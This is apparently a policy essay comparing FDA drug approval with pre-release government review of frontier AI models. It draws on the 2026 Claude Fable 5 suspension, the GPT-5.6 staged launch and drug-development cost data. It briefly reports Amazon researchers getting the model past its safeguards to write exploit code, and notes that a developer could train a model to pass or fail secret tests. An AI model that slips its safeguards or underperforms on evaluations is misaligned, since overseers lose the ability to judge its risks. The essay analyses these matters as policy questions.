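Carpenter and Ezell respond to their own doubts by noting that drug regulation took "the better part of a century" to develop. Vaccines had faced something like a premarket check since 1902, but the approval system for other drugs depended on advances in pharmacology, statistics and cancer research, and it improved partly through the FDA's own experience. On this view, the conditions still missing for AI are a reason to start with lighter rules. Under registration and reporting laws, regulators also have to define a model, decide which tests are informative and check whether companies comply, so they can learn to do this before they have the power to block a release.

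SB 53 follows this approach. Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which acting too early could lock in bad rules and waiting could leave people exposed. The law is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and government bodies can check their claims. The law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research center CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks and also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

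The computation threshold is an early example of such learning. Anthropic supported 10²⁶ operations as a starting point, then called for a tenfold cut less than a year after the law passed. McCandlish said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, had escaped regulation because of the old threshold. Setting the threshold too high would probably be worse in an approval law, since developers would have a strong reason to train just below it and skip the review.

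An AI regulator might also learn faster than the FDA did. 新智元 counted at least 28 flagship models from ten Chinese developers over the same 265 days, in addition to the 14 from Anthropic and OpenAI. Together, that is about 58 a year, close to the 57 novel drugs the FDA had approved in 2026 by late November. A regulator that saw most of these models would soon have many cases to compare. But it could learn little from them if companies redacted the most useful evidence or governments kept their testing methods secret. Some harms will also take time to appear, however many models there are.

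Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge a more basic objection, which is that learning step by step works only if society can recover from its mistakes. The worst AI risks might create conditions that are hard to escape, so they may call for strict rules from the start. Congress was able to tighten drug law after the 1937 poisonings, but a much larger first AI disaster might leave no comparable chance to improve the rules.

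*Certified Safe* argues that this danger is a reason to design an approval system now. It bases the system on aircraft certification, in which the regulator and the manufacturer agree on the requirements and tests in advance. A developer would need permission before a very large training run. During training, which would be monitored, the developer would agree with the regulator on what it must show about the finished model and how. It would then run the agreed tests. The system would save time at the end and would cover theft and internal use as well as sale. But the proposal lists reliable tests and a complete set of requirements among the problems still to solve.

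Strict rules would not remove that difficulty. A regulator that could not measure catastrophic risk might approve a dangerous model because it passed the wrong tests, or refuse a safe one because nobody could prove it was safe. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against adopting the most restrictive rule just because someone can imagine the end of the world. Until better tests exist, a cautious government could still require measures it can check, such as secure storage of a model's parameters, monitoring of its internal use, and a gradual release that the developer can reverse. These would reduce the damage from a mistake, but the regulator would still not know whether the model was safe.

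## The case for a short review with a fixed limit, and two releases held up in 2026

A regulator that can't show a model to be safe in general might still be able to check it for a few grave dangers, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. Some supporters of government review think such a check would take only weeks, and that developers could tolerate the delay if the rules capped its length in advance. They agree with the FDA's critics that the 8 or 12 months now typical for novel drugs would be far too long for AI, and with Hinton and Marcus that a developer shouldn't be the only judge of its own model.

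A narrow review could plausibly be quick. Examiners would not have to weigh benefits or study every use, and they could prepare their tests before the model arrived. Many of those tests can run at the same time, whereas a drug trial has to wait for patients to get better or worse. Developers also test their own models before launch, so examiners could start from those results.

The time limit lets a developer plan and keeps an anxious official from blocking a model by never deciding, but only if missing the deadline has a consequence. Under the 1938 law, a company could sell its drug if the FDA missed the deadline, but today it has to keep waiting for approval. For AI, the difference would matter most when examiners find something worrying on the last day. The 1938 rule would force them to object at once or let the model be released with the question still open, while the present rule would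 let them keep the developer waiting past the deadline.

### A voluntary window of 30 days

The Trump administration first discussed a stricter policy. On May 6, 2026, Hassett said the order under study would treat new models "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The order that officials then drafted was much weaker, asking developers to submit their models voluntarily for up to 90 days.

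President Trump was due to sign the order before technology executives on May 21. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reported that the White House canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington. Trump said he disliked parts of the text and did not want to endanger the American lead over China, according to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026).

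On June 2, Trump signed a revised version that cut the window from 90 days to 30, as IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* noted. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well a model can attack computer systems, with a score above which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would designate it a "covered frontier model". By the same deadline, the agencies were to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, and give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.

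A drug company must also wait 30 days before its first human trial, but the FDA can stop the trial during that time. The order gave officials no similar power over a model. The order's 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "trusted partners" that it and the government select together, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The public gets the model after these partners do. If a developer used the full 30 days and then gave its partners two weeks of early access, the public would wait about six weeks.

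The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license or preclearance for releasing a model. This clause keeps officials from claiming such a power under the order, but it does not limit their powers under other laws. TechTarget, a technology publisher, also doubted that the review would be voluntary in practice for companies that sell to federal agencies or want to.

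The tests cover only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the definition. Tech Policy Press' *Trump abandons FDA for AI proposal* argues that a classified NSA evaluation is not a safety review, because an intelligence agency learns what the model can do and the public does not. The NSA has the expertise to judge hacking ability, but it also breaks into foreign systems, so it may have its own uses for the skills it is supposed to judge.

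### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9, a week after Trump signed the order. Both use the same underlying model. Anthropic put Fable on general sale with strong safeguards and provided Mythos, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners to use in defending computer networks.

Fable had already been through something like a short review. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had spent the preceding weeks red-teaming Fable's safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organizations, for thousands of hours in total. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of tasks.

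At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working at Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration cited national security and said it feared hostile actors could get past the safeguards. The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

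Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's version of what followed. Its staff ran the same exploit task on eight other models, including the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of American organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable came back on July 1, 19 days after the order.

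Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the flaw, but it reports that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the change and considered both extremely strong. If the flaw was still serious, thousands of hours of testing before release had missed it, and a short review can't be the only protection. If it was minor, the government took a model away from its users over something that weaker models could already do. More testing time would not have settled which was true. Anthropic and the government needed an agreed measure of how serious a flaw must be to justify withdrawing a model.

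Anthropic could withdraw Fable quickly because it runs the model on its own servers, and it began cutting off access on the evening the order arrived. A short review is therefore a much safer choice for models like Fable than for open-weight ones.

### GPT-5.6

In the second half of June, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, at first only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

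A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had abilities like those of Mythos, and that the government was not becoming stricter in general. Sam Altman told employees in a memo that this was not OpenAI's preferred long-term approach and that he hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later". OpenAI also pointed out that the government was acting before it had finished the standards that the June order called for.

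The Center for AI Standards and Innovation then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On July 7, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would go on general release on July 9.

People involved disagree about whether this was an approval. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* quotes a source who said the administration had given a "green light". A White House official denied it, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when to release a model. But another source said the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. OpenAI may have been legally free to refuse the request, but the Commerce Department had just shut down its main competitor's best model, so OpenAI probably felt more pressure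 to agree than the word "voluntary" suggests.

The two interventions differed in form:

| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Three days after general release | Before general release |
| Government's action | Export-control order | Request |
| Legally binding? | Yes | No, according to the White House |
| Who kept access | Nobody at first | Approved partners |
| General access | July 1 | July 9 |
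| Time held up | 19 days | About two to three weeks |

The Fable order was a recall, and the GPT-5.6 request produced a staged launch. Congress had not created an approval process for either, so the two cases are evidence of what officials can do in a few weeks, but only indirect evidence of how a statutory review would run.

### Weeks against months

Nineteen days is about a thirteenth of the FDA's 8-month median for priority drugs and a nineteenth of its 12-month median for standard ones. That comparison overstates how fast the AI reviews were, because the FDA examines everything from animal studies to factory conditions, while the dispute over Fable concerned one way around one set of safeguards. A closer match is the FDA's second review of a drug after a company has made simple corrections, which the agency aims to finish within 2 months. Fable's review was still quick by that standard,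 especially since the 19 days included the time Anthropic took to make the fix.

The count of days also leaves out the weeks of joint testing before Fable's launch and whatever testing the government did on GPT-5.6 before its request. Officials had strong reasons to hurry because two of the country's most important companies were pressing for an answer. An office that had to examine every frontier model might not give each one the same attention.

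Still, a 30-day wait would fit the pace of AI releases far better than the FDA's timetable would. Claude Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5 came out about two months apart, so with a 30-day review, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 would each have reached customers about four weeks before the next version was ready. Reviewers would also have only one or two flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI to review at a time, instead of about six with a four-month review.

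How much a delay of weeks matters to a developer depends on its lead. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic decided to postpone training its next model by at least six weeks, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called such a delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A review that applied equally to all of these companies would roughly preserve their order, but a hold on one company, like the one on Fable, lets its competitors gain all the time it loses.

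### Published standards and a right of appeal

The Cato Institute, which opposes FDA-style approval for AI, concluded from the two cases that the government had created a "licensing system in disguise" that was in some ways worse than an open one. Nobody outside the government knew what had made the models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. The public learned of the Amazon report through the press. Anthropic had no formal way to contest the order and had to negotiate in private.

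The FDA does better on each of these points. It gives its reasons for a refusal in writing, now publishes them, and lets the company appeal. Cato still considers the FDA's process deeply flawed, but credits the agency with making decisions on technical grounds, under powers that Congress has defined and oversees. Cato now wants Congress to write a law for frontier AI that covers only significant risks and places checks on the regulators.

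Cato also argues that companies that decline the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The evidence for that is mixed. Anthropic had let the government test Fable before release and lost access to its market anyway, which suggests that cooperation offered little protection. But Bove cites a Politico report that the company had refused requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The Defense Department had also labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. An outsider can't tell whether officials acted on the evidence about Fable, the company's record of resistance, or both. Written reasons would have made that easier to judge.

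AI executives who had supported Trump's promises of deregulation also criticized the improvised approach, calling it worse than anything Biden had proposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*. The White House denied that it was building an approval system. On July 3, while OpenAI was still waiting to release GPT-5.6, the White House's departing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said in an interview that "there will not be an FDA for AI" (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026). He objected to a central agency that would make companies hire "a team of lawyers" before they could release a model.

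Officials have some reason to keep their tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them, and a detailed list of dangerous hacking tasks might help criminals. But a regulator can keep the questions secret and still publish which harms it tests for, how severe a result must be to stop a release, and how long a decision will take. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, contrasts the classified American benchmark with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for sorting systems by risk are public. The White House finished the framework itself in August without releasing it.

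After the Fable dispute, Anthropic began drafting a public scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take the user beyond what existing tools can do?
- For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily could someone else find or obtain it?

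By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored very low on the first question, since weaker models could do the same. An official might have answered the other questions differently, but the scale would at least have shown where the two sides disagreed. It needs a cutoff before anyone can use it to make a decision, and companies that set their own will have an interest in setting it high. Anthropic warned in June that applying the government's apparent standard to everyone would halt new releases, because every known safeguard has some weakness. A regulator could accept that and still set a lower cutoff than Anthropic would.

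An appeal would also have to be fast. If a new version arrives every two months, a developer gains very little by winning its case after six months. A workable law might give a separate panel a week or two to hear an appeal, and keep the model off the market in the meantime only if the regulator had described a specific and serious danger in writing.

### From the September accord to Amodei's proposal

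On September 29 the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, agreeing to "self-police" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The accord encouraged practices such as giving outside evaluators access inside the companies. By early December it had led to no new laws and no real enforcement.

Amodei already wanted compulsory testing before the Fable order. In an essay covered on June 10 by Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he called for mandatory tests for dangers in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over a model and automated AI research. Executive Order 14409 covers only cyberattacks.

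Amodei went further on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined a law built on risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on models whose safeguards haven't kept up with their abilities. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test it. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. It would have to follow a defined procedure that guards against "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", an understandable condition after what had happened to Fable.

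The proposal's best-known number is the length of a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. During the wait, a developer could sell a much more capable new model to customers, provided nobody had blocked the release, but could not use it in internal research to improve the abilities of future models. Amodei wants to stop a chain in which each model quickly builds a stronger successor with little human involvement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, under which it can still use the new model for safety and security work.

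Researchers who estimated how much a short waiting period would slow AI progress found the effect modest. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delay is limited because a company would continue its research with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates use a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group to which Lifland belongs, so their rough agreement adds little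 support. Lifland also stresses that his estimates are highly uncertain.

Lifland supports giving the government the power to block releases and training, but he doubts that a good procedure would get rid of contested judgment calls while the science of measuring risk is so immature. He would go much further than Amodei and pause AI research while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. People who share that view think it will take many years to learn how to control superintelligent AI, so they consider a review of a few weeks too short to deal with the dangers that worry them most.

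David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, attacked Amodei's plan from the other direction, calling it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large developers with a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, but businesses can't afford them for the many small custom models they now build. The objection would be strong against a rule for all AI models, but Amodei's framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, so most of the businesses Sacks has in mind would escape it. A startup trying to catch up with the leaders would still face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor. The exemption also has a drawback, since, as VandeHei and Allen point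 out, safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially open-weight ones.

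## Whether the time goes into testing or into review

A time limit on review can shorten only the review. If Carpenter and Ezell are right that the required experiments take more time and money than the regulator's decision, and the same is true of AI, a 30-day limit on the decision would leave most of the burden in place. The drug record supports their claim, though more clearly for money than for time.

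### Ten years for a typical drug

*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) uses data from 2000 to 2018 to estimate how long drugs spend at each stage and how many move on to the next. Companies often start one phase before the previous one has finished, so the table gives the months from the start of each stage to the start of the next.

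| Stage | Months until the next stage | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal testing | 31.2 | 68.0% |
| Phase 1 | 16.6 | 60.2% |
| Phase 2 | 27.2 | 35.9% |
| Phase 3 | 25.9 | 65.5% |
| FDA review | 16.2 | 88.3% |

The whole path takes 117 months, or nearly ten years, and the FDA's review is 14% of it. Counting only from the first human test, the path takes 86 months and review is 19%. *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) similarly reports 80.8 months from first human test to application, then 16.0 months of review. These averages include years when the FDA was slower. A standard review now typically takes 12 months, which lowers review's share of the time from the first human test to about 15%. A priority review typically takes 8 months, which lowers it to about 10%.

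Multiplying the success rates suggests that about 12 or 13 of every 100 drugs that enter human trials win approval, close to DiMasi and colleagues' 11.8%. The rounded figures in the FDA's public guide imply only six or seven, mainly because they put success in phase 3 at 25 to 30%. By Sertkaya and colleagues' rates, about 14 of the 100 reach an application, and the FDA ultimately rejects one or two of those. The companies' own trials eliminate the other 86.

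### What a new drug costs

Estimates of the cost of a new drug differ widely, partly because they count different things. Sertkaya and colleagues put the cash spent on one successful drug at $173 million. Adding the money lost on failed drugs raises the figure to $516 million. Adding the cost of capital, which is the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited, raises it to $879 million.

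DiMasi and colleagues estimated a much higher $2.56 billion in 2013 dollars, or about $2.8 billion in 2018 dollars. A 2020 study by Wouters and colleagues estimated a mean of $1.34 billion and a median of $985 million. Both studies include the cost of failed drugs and use a 10.5% annual cost of capital, so neither choice explains the gap by itself.

The samples explain part of the difference. Ten multinational companies gave DiMasi and colleagues confidential figures for 106 drugs that the companies had developed themselves. Wouters and colleagues used public accounts, which had enough detail for only 63 of the 355 drugs approved from 2009 to 2018. Most of those 63 came from small and mid-sized companies. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* suggests that large companies' higher trial costs, along with lower estimates of success, may account for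 some of the difference.

Those success rates greatly affect the estimates, because both studies include spending on failed drugs in the cost of each approved one. Suppose a company spends $50 million on a phase 2 trial. DiMasi and colleagues' figures imply that about 20% of drugs entering phase 2 win approval, so the cost per approved drug is $50 million ÷ 0.20, or about $250 million. Wouters and colleagues assumed 35%, which gives about $143 million for the same trial. Public accounts can also omit early laboratory spending, since some companies start reporting a drug's costs only late in animal testing. DiMasi and colleagues attributed 43% of their total to work before human trials.

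Neither figure is clearly right. Outsiders can't check DiMasi and colleagues' data, and the Tufts University center that produced the study gets part of its funding from drug companies. The 2020 study's sample leans toward smaller firms and drugs given accelerated approval. The newest estimate, from researchers at RAND, is nearer the lower figure. In *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025) studied 38 drugs approved in 2019 and found a median cost of $708 million and a mean of $1.31 billion. Excluding two expensive drugs cut the mean to $950 million, so the median is a better guide to the typical cost.

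Failures add far more to the estimated cost of developing a drug than waiting does. The median drug's direct cost was $150 million. Adding the cost of capital raised the estimate to $193 million, and adding the cost of failures raised it to $708 million.

The FDA's review accounts for a small share of spending on drug development. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that it costs $2.6 million per drug, or 1.5% of the cash cost, compared with 68% for the three phases of human trials. When the costs of failed drugs and capital are included, review's share is 2.9%.

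That 2.9% leaves out most of what the wait costs, however. While the FDA reviews a drug, the company earns nothing on the money it has already spent, and the usual accounting charges that loss to the earlier stages. At Sertkaya and colleagues' 11% cost of capital, a wait of 16.2 months multiplies the cost of everything before it by:

e^(0.11 × 16.2 ÷ 12) ≈ 1.16

The stages before review cost $820 million, including the cost of capital. Without the wait for review, they would have cost about $706 million. Review therefore adds about $113 million in lost returns to its own cost of about $25 million, which raises its share of the total from 3% to about 16%, close to its share of the time. Testing still costs more, as Carpenter and Ezell say, but a slow decision is expensive even when the agency spends little on it.

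### Testing that companies would do anyway

Companies would do some of this testing even without a regulator. They want to know early whether a drug is toxic or useless, because large trials are expensive and injured patients can sue. Phase 1 and much of phase 2 serve that purpose. Hospitals and insurers would probably also demand some evidence before paying for a new drug.

Companies would be most tempted to economize on Phase 3. By Sertkaya and colleagues' estimates, it costs $89 million, just over half the cash cost of a successful drug. The FDA found many ineffective drugs among its pre-1962 approvals, which suggests that companies did not always run convincing trials of effectiveness on their own.

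Grabowski and colleagues estimated that the 1962 law multiplied the average cost of a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, which implies that the law was responsible for roughly 44 to 57% of the cost at the time. That share may be quite different now because trial methods and the demands of insurers and courts have changed, so "about half" is an informed guess at best.

Cost estimates can also count trials the regulator never asked for as a cost of regulation. Mulcahy and colleagues counted the trials that companies completed before a drug's first approval, including trials for other diseases. One of their two most expensive drugs was alpelisib, a cancer drug that its developer was testing for many uses at once. Companies also run trials after approval, which cost an average of about $41 million per drug according to Sertkaya and colleagues. The FDA requires some of those studies, but others help companies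 sell the drug or win approval for new uses.

### Rules before the first human trial

American companies need far longer than the FDA's 30-day waiting period to start a first human trial. According to *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan from the FDA's parent department, HHS, they average 380 days between requesting an early meeting with the FDA and submitting their application. Ethics review and hospital contracts can then take up to 13 more months.

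In Australia, a company can start many trials by notifying the regulator, though an outside ethics committee still reviews both the science and the ethics. IFP's *Why Biotech Companies Go to Australia to Test New Drugs* (2026), from a think tank that favors reform, estimates that getting from choosing a drug candidate to giving the first dose takes about 19 months there and about 26.5 months in the United States. The FDA's 30-day review accounts for less than 4% of the US time.

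The largest part of the gap comes from manufacturing data. The FDA lets companies adapt their manufacturing standards to a small early trial, but IFP argues that the agency's guidance is so vague that companies apply nearly commercial standards as a precaution. For example, developing and validating one new test of a biologic's potency can take six months to a year. Companies commonly do this before the first trial, although the FDA does not formally require full validation so early. HHS also accepts that the FDA has left companies unsure of what it wants.

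The comparison suggests that about 70% of the American preparation time would remain under Australia's lighter rules. This figure is approximate because IFP relied heavily on interviews and its timelines vary with the type of drug. But the comparison shows why the split between testing and review can mislead. A company may spend months on an unnecessary test because it fears a reviewer's objection, and those months will appear in the record as testing. An AI regulator that did not say how much evidence was enough could cause the same problem even if it met a 30-day deadline.

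Drug companies have responded by moving early trials abroad. HHS reports that China's share of the world's phase 1 trials passed the American share in 2021. North American biotechnology companies now sponsor 42% of Australia's phase 1 cancer trials, according to IFP. Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) reports Makary's estimate that going from a first meeting request to trial permission takes about 380 days in the United States and 220 in China. Australia also attracts trials by refunding 43.5% of research spending, including trial costs, to biotechnology companies without revenue. IFP says that more than 18,000 Australian trials since 2006 have produced no evidence of worse safety, although serious harm is so rare in early trials that a modest difference would be hard to detect.

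In its fiscal 2027 budget request, the FDA asked Congress to create a Clinical Trial Notification Pathway. Despite its name, the pathway would be an optional, faster version of the existing application for some phase 1 trials that already have enough laboratory data. Companies could replace some animal studies with other validated methods. BioCentury's *FDA proposing pathway to cut time to first-in-human trials* (2026) called the proposal more ambitious than the policies of Australia, China or Britain because it would change the evidence required as well as the speed of review, but warned that it could take years to put into effect. The FDA's pilot program, which needs no new law, keeps the agency's power to stop a trial. BioCentury (2026) reported in August that companies would begin submitting applications through the pilot in 2027. Until then, there will be no results to show whether clearer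 advice shortens the preparation.

### What Covid-19 vaccines overlapped

The Covid-19 vaccines show how much time a company can save without skipping a stage. Pfizer and BioNTech first gave their vaccine to volunteers in April 2020. They combined phases 2 and 3 in one trial, which began on July 27 and enrolled about 44,000 people. They applied for emergency authorization on November 20, and the FDA granted it on December 11. Authorization came less than eight months after the first human test, compared with about seven years for a typical drug, and the FDA's decision took three weeks of that time.

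Companies also built up production while the trials were running. They would have lost their investment if the vaccines had failed, but governments limited the potential loss by agreeing to buy doses in advance or paying some of the cost. Overlapping the work put money at risk without giving the public an unproven vaccine.

Some steps could not overlap. The researchers had to wait until enough volunteers caught Covid-19 to compare the vaccine with a placebo, and this wait was short only because the disease was spreading so fast. The FDA wanted them to follow at least half of the volunteers for two months after their last dose, so that most side effects would have time to appear. Emergency authorization also requires less evidence than full approval, which the Pfizer vaccine did not receive until August 2021.

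Ordinary drug development already overlaps trial phases to some extent. In Sertkaya and colleagues' data, the three phases add up to 100 months but take only 70 months from start to finish. Companies could overlap them further, but they would then pay for more large trials of drugs that were about to fail. Only about 36% of drugs move on from phase 2, so the extra spending would usually not be worth it.

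### How long AI evaluations take

Most tests of an AI model can finish much sooner than a drug trial because testers do not have to wait for a disease to develop. METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 model before its release in April 2025. Outside testing of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in 2026 also took weeks, and the June executive order allowed up to 30 days.

These are the periods that developers and officials allowed, but a thorough evaluation might need longer. Amazon's researchers found a way past some of Fable's safeguards even after the testing. More computers can speed up automated tests, but people need time to invent new attacks, read what the model did and work out whether an odd result is a fault in the model or in the test.

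Tests with human participants take longer. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4 could help people plan to acquire a biological weapon by giving some participants the model and others only the internet, with up to two days to write a plan. Laboratory trials take longer still. From June to August 2025, the research organization Active Site ran a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks resembling the steps for producing a virus. Those with AI models were not significantly more likely to complete the core sequence of tasks than those with only the internet. By the time the results appeared in early 2026, developers had released stronger models.

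Some harms also take a long time to observe, however fast the computers are. A regulator that wanted to know whether months of conversation with a model made users emotionally dependent on it would have to wait those months. The same is true of slow changes in how criminals use a model. A rule limited to hacking or weapons could avoid most of this waiting, unlike a rule that required proof of general safety.

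### A low and a high estimate

The estimates below run from the day a developer finishes a model to the day it may release it to everyone. Both assume the developer does its own routine tests during post-training, so those tests add no time.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tests | 3 weeks | Done during the human studies |
| Studies with human participants | None before release | 4 months |
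| Monitored release to a limited group | None required | 3 months |
| Regulator's decision | 1 week | 12 months |
| Average added by failed first attempts | 4 days | 3.8 months |
| Total | About 1 month | About 23 months |

The low estimate assumes a law that covers a few grave dangers, with criteria published in advance and examiners ready to start. It allows three weeks for outside testing, which matches METR's time with o3, and one week for a decision. The week for a decision is an assumption, and so is the failure rate of one model in five. Each failure adds 19 days, the time Fable was off the market, which averages about 4 days per model across all models.

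The high estimate assumes that a developer must prove general safety on something like the FDA's terms. It allows two months for a laboratory study as long as Active Site's, and two more to recruit participants and analyze the results. The limited release lasts two months, as long as the follow-up for the Covid-19 vaccines, and its analysis takes another month. The decision takes as long as a standard drug review. As in the earlier example of 100 drug companies, 32% of developers fail at first and need another 12 months to correct the problem and go through a second review.

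The high estimate is more than twenty times the low one, and most of the difference comes from the regulator's timetable. Review and repeat attempts take up about 70% of the total in the high case, whereas review takes less than 20% of a typical drug's time from first human test to approval. Carpenter and Ezell's claim therefore holds for drugs but could fail for AI, at least for time, if an agency copied the FDA's review without its years of trials. A 30-day decision would cut the high estimate to about 8 months for a model that passed the first time. Running the human studies alongside the limited release would cut it to 5 months, but only if the regulator let some users have the model before those studies finished.

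Approval would not add all of this time to what developers already spend before a release. Under the low estimate, a developer that already gives outsiders three weeks would wait only about 11 days longer. Under the high estimate, nearly all 23 months would be new, because developers do not normally wait for long human studies before a release. Neither estimate includes time for a separate approval before training or internal use.

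## What a delay in releasing an AI model would cost

Approval might delay a model by one month or by nearly two years. The net loss from that delay depends on what people would have done with the model and how much harm the wait prevents. Economists have estimated the corresponding benefits and harms for drugs by studying the user-fee law of 1992, which sped up the FDA's reviews.

### What faster drug review was worth

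In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) combined sales figures for American drugs with the FDA's review time for each one and the dates when unsafe drugs left the market. They used these data to estimate how much companies gained in profits and how much patients gained in value beyond what buyers paid for a drug.

By their estimate, faster review was worth $7 to $11 billion to companies and $7 to $20 billion to patients. The range for patients is wide because their gain depends on how much control companies had over prices while their patents lasted. The total, $14 to $31 billion, was equivalent to saving 140,000 to 310,000 years of life.

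They compared this gain with a loss of at most about 56,000 life-years from drugs that proved unsafe. They deliberately set that figure high by attributing every safety withdrawal since the 1992 law passed to the law itself, and by assuming that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. Even so, the lowest estimate of the gain is two and a half times the loss.

The figure for life-years gained matches the dollar gain divided by $100,000 per year of life. Nobody counted patients who lived longer, so the figure is less reliable than it sounds. Sales may also overstate a drug's value, since insured patients pay only part of the price and doctors sometimes prescribe a new drug when an old one would be good enough.

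A worse problem is that the estimate of harm relies on reports people send to the FDA when they suspect a drug has hurt someone, and these reports miss many cases. If they captured less than 40% of the harm, the total harm could exceed the lowest estimate of the gain, and below 18% it could exceed the highest. Vioxx, a very popular painkiller that caused heart attacks, was one of the withdrawn drugs, so undercounting its harm alone might reverse the result.

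A later paper by Philipson and Sun estimates the gain from faster review at $18 to $31 billion and the safety cost at most $5.6 to $16.6 billion. At the pessimistic end of both ranges, the net gain is only $1.4 billion. Faster review probably did more good than harm if the reports were reasonably complete, but the size of the benefit is quite uncertain.

### A simple formula

The same comparison works for any product that a regulator holds back:

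Net cost of delay = B × T − H

B is the product's benefit per month over the best available substitute, T is the delay in months, and H is the expected harm that the delay prevents.

If a drug treats a disease that has no other treatment, B is the drug's whole benefit. Suppose the drug would save 100 lives a month and the review takes 8 months, so 800 people die waiting. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance of a hidden fault that would kill 3,000 people, and that the review would catch it half the time. H is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 3,000, or 150 lives, and the review causes a net loss of 650 lives.

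If an older drug already saves 95 of those 100 people, B falls to 5 lives a month and 40 people die because of the wait. H is still 150, so the same review now saves a net 110 lives.

A new AI model usually resembles the second drug, because its predecessor stays on sale. If the new model would be worth $1 billion a month to its users and the old one is worth $900 million, a three-month delay costs $300 million. That delay would be worthwhile if it had more than a 0.6% chance of preventing a flaw that could do $50 billion of damage. But a delay avoids harm only if somebody uses the time to fix the model, reject it or prepare for it. Otherwise, most of the harm is just postponed by three months.

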